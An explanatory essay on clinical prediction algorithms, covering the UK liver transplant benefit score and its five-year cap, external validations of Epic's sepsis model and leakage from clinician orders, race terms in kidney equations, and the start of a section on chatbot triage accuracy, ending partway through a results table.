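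The UK scheme applies to livers from donors declared dead by brain criteria. Centers still choose who receives a liver from a donor who died after their heart stopped. The British Liver Trust lists three groups of adults in the scheme: people with chronic liver disease, people with hepatocellular carcinoma (a cancer that starts in the liver), and people with less common problems known as variant syndromes. The last group gets about a tenth of the offers by random draw. The Transplant Benefit Score ranks everyone else on the ordinary list.

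Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models behind the score. One estimates how long a patient would survive on the waiting list. The other estimates survival after a transplant. A commentary on the BMJ blog site puts the inputs at 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. The score is the difference between the two estimates, counted over five years:

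score = ∫₀⁵ S_transplant(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_list(t) dt

Here S(t) is the chance that the patient is alive after t years. Each integral is the area under a survival curve, which equals the average number of years the patient would live during the next five. Neither can exceed five years, however long the patient might live afterwards.

### Why year six counts for nothing

Suppose one liver is available for two patients, and for simplicity that we know how long each would live. A 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one. A 62-year-old would live 1 year without one and 15 with one.

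| Basis for ranking | 30-year-old | 62-year-old | First in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need: life without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year | 62-year-old |
| Utility: life with a transplant | 40 years | 15 years | 30-year-old |
| Benefit: full gain | 37 years | 14 years | 30-year-old |
| Benefit within five years | 5 − 3 = 2 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years | 62-year-old |

The five-year limit reverses the order that a ranking by full benefit would give. If a new drug let the 30-year-old live to 90 after her transplant, her score would still be 2. If nearly everyone who gets a transplant survives five years, the first integral is close to five for all of them. The score then depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without a liver, so the ranking by benefit comes close to a ranking by need.

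According to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organizations, the scheme's designers set the limit because they lacked longer-term data at the time. The organizations ask the service to give more weight to years beyond the fifth now that more data exist. However, a modest extension might do little. With a ten-year limit, the two invented patients would score 7 and 9, and the 30-year-old would move ahead only if the limit exceeded 17 years. Real survival is uncertain, and some older recipients die within ten years, so in practice an extension would begin to help younger patients before the limit reached 17 years. But forecasts that long are based on transplant patients treated with the medicine of twenty years ago.

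A strong argument for the ranking that the limit produces is that the 30-year-old can wait. If a second suitable liver arrives in two years, giving the first one to the 62-year-old saves both people, but if she gets the first one, he dies before the second arrives. Total life-years therefore depend on the sequence of offers, which is not included in a score calculated for one liver at a time. The argument holds only if the 30-year-old receives a liver before she dies.

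In the example, she has one year left after two years on the list, so her score has risen from 2 to 4, which matches the score of a new 62-year-old in the same condition. The time limit alone would make her wait until she was as ill as the older patients, but it would not exclude her.

### Findings on younger patients

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to receive a transplant however ill they become. PSC Support quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues in which older patients, even those too well to meet the minimum criteria for the list, had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe and urgent disease.

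The five-year limit alone cannot produce this result, because it gives equally urgent patients equal scores. The rest of the explanation must be largely how the models use age. Older people probably do die sooner without a transplant than younger people with the same blood results, so a model that includes age will predict shorter survival without a transplant for them, and therefore a larger gain from having one. Over a whole lifetime, the younger patient's longer survival after surgery would offset this, but the five-year limit removes that offset.

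Even so, the result is hard to justify medically, because a person who is too well for the list should have little to gain from a transplant in five years. The result comes from a model's predictions, though, and those older patients would not have competed for a liver. It therefore shows how strongly age affects the score, but not how many younger people missed out on a liver because of it.

Waiting times give more direct evidence. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*, which relays a BBC report, says that before the scheme patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The article gives the later gap as 156 days in one place and more than 200 in another, possibly because the age groups differ, but both figures are several times the earlier gap.

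A longer wait harms even patients who survive it. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and is usually diagnosed in a person's twenties or thirties. One patient in the joint statement waited more than three years and became too ill to work. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had planned suicide while on the list. The score counts every month on the list as a full month of life, so it gives no weight to constant infections or unbearable itching that a transplant would end. Survival is a much better target than cost, but it only approximates what patients want from a new liver.

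### The defense and the evidence on deaths

agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* reports that the health service responded to the criticism in 2023 by saying it has to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible. About 700 people in the UK are waiting for a liver at any time. The service compared the options in simulations before it adopted the scheme. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, compared with the existing arrangement, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the most life-years across the population.

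Early results fitted that forecast. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not get worse. Older patients did receive a larger share of the livers, and younger patients a smaller share, but death rates on the list also became similar across age groups. People who think a fair system should give everyone on the list the same chance of staying alive could call that a success, but those who think a 30-year-old has more to lose would not.

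The longer record is less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that in the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. The yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12% since. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed detectably, which is mildly reassuring because the scheme sends more livers to older people.

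None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the score. The UK began sharing livers nationally on the same day it began ranking by benefit, and wider sharing could have reduced deaths under almost any sensible ranking. The pandemic also disrupted the scheme, and for more than three months in 2020 centers could give an offered liver to any urgent patient. A fairer test would run the current score, a version without the time limit, and a simple ranking by need on the same recent patients and donors, then report deaths and life-years by age.

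The published aims also do not settle how to judge the result, because reducing deaths on the list and gaining more years from each liver can conflict, as they do in the example. The five-year limit favors reducing deaths on the list. The BMJ commentary credits algorithms with forcing people to make their values explicit, but a limit inside an integral is explicit only to the few who know it is there. PSC Support complains that the weight of each input is unclear, and asks for peer review of the calculation and a version that patients can understand.

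### Patients with cancer

The score had a different weakness for patients with cancer. In a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the score's results made sense and argued for transparency. The charities cite this letter in their statement when discussing an unintended consequence for people with hepatocellular carcinoma. They say the service adjusted the algorithm in response to monitoring, and ask whether the change has worked.

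The subtraction makes such problems easy to create, because an error in either estimate changes the score by the same amount. Suppose two patients have the same liver blood tests, but one also has a tumor. With a transplant, each would live 4.5 of the next five years. Without one, the patient with only liver disease would live 3 years and the patient with cancer 2, so a transplant would gain them 1.5 and 2.5 years. If the model misses the danger of the tumor and predicts that the patient with cancer would live 4 years without a transplant, his score drops to 0.5 and he ranks below the other patient instead of above him.

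US data show why blood tests can mislead here. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* covered adults on waiting lists between 2010 and 2019. Average survival without a transplant was always lower for patients with cancer. At the same level of liver failure, except in the most severe cases, they also gained more years from a transplant than patients without cancer. But most patients with cancer gained only 0.12 to 1.96 years over five years, compared with 2.48 to 3.45 for most patients without it, because surgeons usually operated on them while their livers still worked fairly well. A scheme may therefore be right to give cancer patients lower priority on average, but it is probably wrong if it ranks them below other patients with equal liver function.

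### Revisions up to 2026

The service has changed the score several times without changing its basic design. When statisticians tried to update the estimates with newer patients, they got "some unexpected results", according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021). They traced part of the problem to which year's registrations they used as the baseline, and the advisory group agreed to use patients who joined the list between 2013 and 2016 instead of the earliest year. The choice of baseline can move patients up or down the list. A companion paper on methods describes how the team split transplant patients by whether they had cancer, examined the size and number of tumors, and compared 14 simulations of who would have received a liver.

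The new estimates took effect in October 2022. In May 2023 the service set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although the weight had been statistically significant. The pneumonia researchers chose a readable model so that they could make this kind of manual edit.

Other changes came more slowly. In *NLOS*, a response to the draft of an official review in September 2025, the charity PSC Support protested that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier were still not in use. The draft recommended that a new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted input. It also proposed a need-based score that includes quality of life, along with extra points for certain diagnoses, an appeals process and a tool people could use to calculate a score themselves.

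A move toward need would not by itself help younger patients. In the invented example, ranking by need puts the 62-year-old first, as the capped score does. It would also mean dropping the charities' earlier request to count more of the years after a transplant, since a ranking purely by need counts none of them. Younger patients would gain more from the change in how the score uses age and from extra points for diseases such as primary sclerosing cholangitis. PSC Support accepts a needs-based score only with such adjustments. Until a new scheme has been shown to work, PSC Support wants centers to keep control of livers from donors declared dead after their hearts stopped, because doctors have used these livers to help patients to whom the score gives low priority. They made up about a quarter of UK liver transplants from deceased donors in the current scheme's first seven and a half years.

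Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* at the end of the year that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written the 2023 letter about implausible output.

### Inputs that mean different things in different groups

The care-management score predicted the wrong target, and the liver score measured outcomes over too short a period. A model can avoid both mistakes and still misjudge a group of patients because the same input means something different for them than for others. A mildly abnormal liver blood test is a good sign for a patient whose only danger is liver failure, but it reveals little about the danger from a tumor.

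Missing care can distort a model's inputs as well as its target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped predict stroke. These factors aren't relevant to the disease but identify people who use a lot of health care, so a model that relies on them may work less well for people who use little. The checklist distinguishes this problem from "label bias", its term for a target that is a poor proxy for the real goal.

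Finding a misleading input takes a different check from finding a wrong target. Comparing predicted with observed outcomes in each group can expose a misleading input. The care-management score would have passed that check, because it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. A liver model that predicted five-year survival perfectly at every age could also pass, because the check would not cover survival beyond five years. To find errors in the target, someone has to compare it with the goal.

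One well-known attempt to correct an input by group comes from kidney medicine. Doctors use a patient's creatinine level, age and sex to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. In the data behind a widely used 2009 equation, Black participants had better filtration on average than other people with the same creatinine level, so the developers multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159. A result of 18 became 20.9 if the patient was recorded as Black. In the United States, patients could generally begin to accumulate waiting time for a donated kidney at 20 or below, so the multiplier could make a Black patient start later.

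The correction reflected a real average difference in the study data, but it applied that average to everyone labeled Black on a form, including people of mixed ancestry. The usual explanation, that Black people have more muscle, had weak support. The developers published an equation without race in 2021. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports a similar decision two years later, when a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society advised against using race to interpret lung tests.

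Even without the race term, the same creatinine level can reflect different kidney function in different people. The 2021 equation tends to slightly underestimate filtration in Black patients and slightly overestimate it in others. Laboratories can reduce the error by also measuring cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle. This test costs more than recording a patient's race, but it measures something in the patient's body.

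## The Epic Sepsis Model: how accuracy changed outside the developer's tests

The sepsis model that Epic Systems supplies with its medical-record software used measurements of the patient alongside entries that show what a doctor has already decided to do, such as an order for antibiotics. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUROC in independent tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The formula was the same in each test, but the hospitals, the definition of sepsis and the point at which researchers stopped counting predictions differed.

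### What the model computes

Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. They could add it to their existing record systems. Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, puts Epic's share of US hospitals and health systems at 56%.

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, to make it less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. It used demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic trained it on data from about 405,000 hospital visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The software recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

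### The Michigan validation

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. They studied 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%).

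At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations (6,971) and missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The positive predictive value is 843 / 6,971, or about 12%, so clinicians would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* puts that number at 15 with one alert per patient, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. It gives 109 if clinicians reassess a patient every time the score exceeds the threshold and look for sepsis that will develop within four hours.

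An alert is most useful when doctors have not yet noticed the illness. The model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, but 60% of them received antibiotics in time anyway. It flagged 843 others, of whom 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors were therefore late in treating roughly 870 patients with sepsis, and the model flagged about a fifth of them. It flagged 38 hospitalizations in total for each of those 183 patients. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* says the model identified only 7% of the patients clinicians had missed, but that figure is 183 divided by all 2,552 sepsis cases, including those treated in time.

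### Epic's reply about the threshold

Epic disputed the study and said the researchers had picked a low threshold. But the threshold they used, 6, was within Epic's recommended range, and the hospital's operations committee had chosen it for alerts. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but probably more missed cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC.

A later study of five hospitals compared the model with three simple scoring rules, SIRS, SOFA and qSOFA. The model was more accurate at higher thresholds, but it gave later warnings and missed more cases, as TechTarget reports. This time Epic objected that the threshold was too high. A spokesperson says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* that it was several points above what most Epic customers use, and that a lower one would give earlier alerts. Both objections are correct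 about the direction of the effect, but a lower threshold also causes more false alarms, and the Michigan study showed how many to expect at a threshold of 6.

### Three definitions of sepsis, one set of scores

No single laboratory test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to define it using the data in the patient's record. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

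The definition of sepsis can greatly change the model's measured sensitivity. Suppose 100 patients meet clinical criteria for sepsis, but doctors recognize and bill only 60 of them. The model flags 48 of those 60 and 8 of the other 40. Its sensitivity is 48 / 60, or 80%, by the billing definition and 56 / 100, or 56%, by the clinical definition, for the same alerts. The billing definition also counts the 8 correct alerts about unrecognized patients as false alarms, even though those alerts would have helped most.

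The published results fit this pattern. One hospital that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes found an AUROC of 0.83 for the original model, the top of the range Epic reported.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured the effect directly. They tested the scores Epic's newer model gave in 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England against three common definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, requires organ damage and a suspected infection, identified in the record by a culture and antibiotics. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to grade hospitals, requires organ damage and signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast heart rate. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event requires organ damage, a culture and a sustained course of antibiotics. The last two columns of the table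 use a threshold that balances sensitivity against false alarms.

| Definition | Visits that met it | AUROC | Flagged visits that met it | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC but not the highest positive predictive value, because fewer than half as many visits met SEP-1 as met Sepsis-3.

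Another limitation of Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event is that both require a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated is counted as not having it. If the model flagged that patient, the alert is scored as a false alarm, and if it didn't, its silence is scored as correct. Hospitals most want a warning system for these patients, but an automated study of records cannot identify them.

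The formal time of onset may also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Clinicians answering a sepsis survey are probably more alert to the disease than a doctor on a busy ward. Still, a warning 3.4 hours before the patient meets the criteria may come after an attentive doctor would have acted.

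### How an order can reveal suspicion

Test orders are a common source of leakage. Doctors request blood cultures and lactate tests when they suspect a serious infection, so the order is evidence of sepsis even before the result comes back. Jenna Wiens, who led a later Michigan study, suspects in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's inputs encode the doctors' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

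Suppose a patient has a fever at 8:00 and a score of 3, which we'll treat as a 3% risk for simplicity. At 9:00 her doctor suspects sepsis and orders an antibiotic. If the model's weight for antibiotics is 1.1, the order triples its estimated odds of sepsis (e^1.1 ≈ 3), and the score rises to 8.5 even though her condition hasn't changed. The model then alerts the doctor who has just ordered the drug. At 11:00 a blood test shows kidney damage, and she meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

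The model is credited with almost two hours of warning if a study counts all scores before 11:00, but the same case is recorded as missed if the study stops at 9:00. The prediction at 9:15 may be accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. The weight of 1.1 would also fit past records well, since patients who receive antibiotics have sepsis more often. The decision to treat makes the model look good at detecting sepsis, much as the effects of treatment made a dangerous condition look safe in the pneumonia data.

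### Scoring only the predictions made before treatment

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the model's accuracy came from this source. The researchers used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers scored the same model three times, with an earlier cut-off each time.

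| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, the positive predictive value was about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so a nurse who followed the alerts would have found sepsis about as often as one who checked patients at random. When the team counted only predictions made before a given type of order, the AUROC was lowest for blood cultures (0.53) and highest for fluids (0.61).

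The Epic model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 partly because an earlier cut-off leaves less information. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, and 79 by the time the criteria were met. To separate this effect from any reliance on what doctors did, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If that 0.09 drop is the effect of predicting earlier, the remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop may reflect its reliance on doctors' actions. The split is rough because the two models differ in other ways.

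The method also puts the model at some disadvantage because it uses each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had many more chances to reach a high score. That could help explain an AUROC below 0.5. Some of the orders may also have been unrelated to sepsis. Even so, 0.47 is so far below a useful AUROC that correcting for these problems seems unlikely to make the first version useful as an early warning.

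Epic responded that other organizations had studied the same model in clinical use and had published on its benefits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Patient outcomes are the right standard for judging the model, but there is little evidence that it improves them. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that it may, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of death from sepsis in the hospital fell by 44% after alerts began.

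That study identified sepsis by billing codes, and alerts may lead doctors to diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital used to diagnose 100 severe cases a year, of whom 20 died. After the alerts begin, it also diagnoses 50 mild cases, of whom 1 dies. The death rate drops from 20% to 14% even if the alerts save nobody.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that replaces the single formula with many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A hospital can retrain the new version on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organizations still used the original.

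*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test. They collected scores from 227,091 visits at four health systems, each of which had retrained the model locally. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases included in the study.

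| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first sepsis-related order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The result in the second row is the most encouraging, because the original model failed the equivalent test. In patients who had sepsis, the new version's score also crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting it.

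The last row is less encouraging. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, this left 70% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of those, or about 42% of all sepsis cases.

The difference between these AUROCs and the 0.63 from 2021 doesn't by itself show that the model improved. The earlier study covered people admitted to the hospital, while the new one includes everyone who came to the emergency department. Many of those visitors have a minor injury, and any reasonable model will rank them below a patient with sepsis, which raises the AUROC. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The better comparison is between the two versions on the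 same visits, where the original scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and the new version did better at every site.

Even that comparison may slightly favor the new version, because its alerts were live while the old one ran in the background. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. If the patient also has organ damage from another cause, those orders can cause her to be classified as a Sepsis-3 case, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility, but they found that the share of patients with sepsis had not changed after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

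Dutta and colleagues ran their model silently, so it could not influence doctors in this way. They write that its accuracy did not decline significantly when they counted only predictions made before doctors recognized sepsis. But for Sepsis-3, they had set the time of onset at the first culture or antibiotic, so leaving out predictions made after those orders could hardly change the result. The lactate test was not part of that definition, and when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. That is still much better than chance, but it suggests that the new version, whose inputs still include medications and procedures, also depends partly on information that appears once doctors are worried.

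### Why hospitals get different results

The new version did better at Emory and MetroHealth, which include community and safety-net hospitals, than at the two large referral centers. An earlier study of the original model found a similar pattern in more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals. The original model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patients on chemotherapy may have a fast pulse, low blood pressure and abnormal blood counts without sepsis, so these signs are weaker evidence of sepsis in them.

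Accuracy also depends on when sepsis begins. Patients who arrive with an infection tend to show a recognizable pattern within hours, but sepsis that begins in the second week of a complicated stay is harder to predict. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), from the New York hospital group Northwell Health, pooled outside tests of several Epic models from 22 studies, with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model had a mean AUROC of 0.65. The best result was 0.79, for a score that predicts transfer to intensive care or death. Every model's average was lower than Epic's own figure, and for three models, including the sepsis model, it fell below the range of uncertainty that Epic had reported. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision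 support tools show modest performance* summarizes the review's results.

Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, and cited the 2026 validation at four health systems. This is a fair defense of the new sepsis model, but a hundred or more organizations were still using the old one on their patients in 2025. The pooled 0.65 is also hard to apply to any particular hospital, because it averages studies that differed widely in design and patients.

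### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke University's hospitals developed Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model that did better in its external test than Epic's model did in its first. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran Sepsis Watch on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 and varied little between sites.

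A model built at an academic center therefore kept its accuracy in community hospitals, which had not been shown for Epic's original model. But comparing its score with Epic's 0.63 exaggerates the gap between the two products, because Sepsis Watch was tested only on emergency visits, where ranking patients is easiest. Another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. A useless model scores no higher than the share of patients who have the disease. Sepsis Watch scored 0.177 to 0.252 in Ohio, and Epic's second version scored 0.24 under the Sepsis-3 definition at Mass General Brigham. The two studies used different patients, so they can't show which model is better, but both models would produce many false alarms.

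The study tested the model on records of past visits, from 2020 and 2021, so it could not show how Summa's doctors would have responded to the warnings.

### What a hospital can do

Mass General Brigham's preparations are a good model for a hospital considering such software. It trained Epic's second version on about 250,000 of its own visits from early 2023, then ran it silently from March to August 2024. The researchers checked a random sample of 35 records to confirm that their automated definitions of sepsis worked. A hospital that already depends on the old version could calculate the new scores in the background while the old alerts continue, since it can't simply switch those alerts off for six months.

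Running the model silently gives a hospital the data it needs to set its own threshold. The score that caught 60% of included cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all visits. For patients admitted through the emergency department, a threshold of 18 gave the best balance, catching 69% of cases but still flagging 36% of the patients.

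Whether such numbers are acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. Kamran and colleagues cite a suggestion that 60% of alerts should be right, but at Mass General Brigham, fewer than 50% of alerts from Epic's second version were right at any threshold. The 60% target seems too strict if a nurse responds to each alert with a two-minute check, since missing sepsis can be fatal, but more reasonable if each alert leads to antibiotics, which can harm people who don't need them.

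A hospital that counts alerts per true case of sepsis has to specify the period in which a case counts. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, staff would have to handle 4 to 8 alerts for each case at any time in the stay, but 21 to 35 for each case within the next 12 hours. The first range suits a hospital that uses alerts to put patients on a watch list, and the second suits one that expects a doctor to come at once.

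In the 2021 Michigan data, the model flagged about 22 hospitalizations a day. Two or three of them involved sepsis, and about one every two days involved sepsis that doctors had not treated in time. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions but does not make any alert more likely to be right.

After launch, the hospital needs to watch for drift, a change in performance as patients, equipment or habits change. Dutta and colleagues calculated accuracy week by week and found no drift over the six months they studied. As in the radiotherapy example, tracking AUROC alone would not be enough. Kamran and colleagues cite evidence that the original model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, but raised alerts at very different rates in the two groups. The hospital should therefore also track the number of alerts and the share that are right, and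 decide in advance who can switch the model off.

Live alerts also influence the orders used to define sepsis in the records, so automated monitoring can come to overstate the model's accuracy. To check for this, doctors could periodically review a random sample of full charts without seeing the scores. The sample should include patients who were never flagged or treated, because automated definitions that require treatment leave out cases of sepsis that everyone missed.

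## Chatbots that triage patients: how the description of symptoms changes the advice

A person who asks a chatbot whether her headache needs a doctor usually gives it only what she types, whereas the Epic model calculates its score from a hospital record. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. According to Digital Health Insights, about 70% of the health conversations on OpenAI's chatbot take place outside normal clinic hours, when it is harder to check the answer with a doctor.

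A chatbot can under-triage a case by rating it as less urgent than it is, or over-triage it by rating it as more urgent. Under-triage can lead to a patient's death, while over-triage wastes time and money and fills waiting rooms.

### From a description to an urgency rating

A large language model splits the patient's message into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Any word in the message can affect the advice, even one unrelated to the illness, because the model has no separate formula for urgency with a fixed list of inputs.

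Suppose the answer must be a single letter, and the realistic choices are C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) and D (go to the emergency department now). If d is the score of D minus the score of C, then

probability of D = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Suppose d is 0.2, so the probability of D is 55%. If the patient adds that a friend thinks it's nothing, and this lowers d by 0.6, the probability of D falls to 40%, and a system that always picks the more likely letter switches to C. In an obvious stroke, d might be 5. The same remark would then lower the probability of D only from 99.3% to 98.8%, and the system would still pick D. These numbers are invented, but they show why an irrelevant remark should matter mostly in close cases.

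Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the final letter depends partly on that text. After writing that a patient's steady voice is reassuring, a model is more likely to answer C.

When a patient leaves a symptom out of a typed message, nothing shows that it is missing. A hospital model, by contrast, has a field for blood pressure, so its designers can see when the value is missing and decide what to do about it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it reached its peak within seconds, which would suggest bleeding around the brain. The tool doesn't ask about this, and it assigns her to routine follow-up.

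In a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, researchers cut the patient history from complete to 20% complete. The share of cases in which a model flagged the information as insufficient for a decision rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. A careful nurse would have asked more questions in nearly all of the cases with reduced histories.

Sivanathan (affiliated with the company Atman Labs) and colleagues blame the way developers train these models. Training rewards a model first for continuing text plausibly and then for giving answers that people like, and neither reward reflects how much worse a missed hemorrhage is than an unnecessary scan. This may explain part of the problem, but it can't be a fixed limit, because the same models sometimes ask questions. Researchers can measure how often they do so and whether that is often enough.

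### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a health service for the public. Two days later, a team mostly from Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage advice. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Three physicians assigned each case a level from A to D, using clinical guidelines:

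- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Half of the 60 descriptions had one correct level. The other half were "edge cases", in which the physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels.

The team then varied four details that should rarely affect urgency. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. Some messages included a remark from someone close to the patient, and some mentioned an obstacle such as poor insurance. Combining these details gave 16 variants of each description, or 960 messages in all. The team sent each message once, in a new conversation. The service was running on a version of GPT-5 mini that reasons before it answers.

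| Correct level (clear cases) | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

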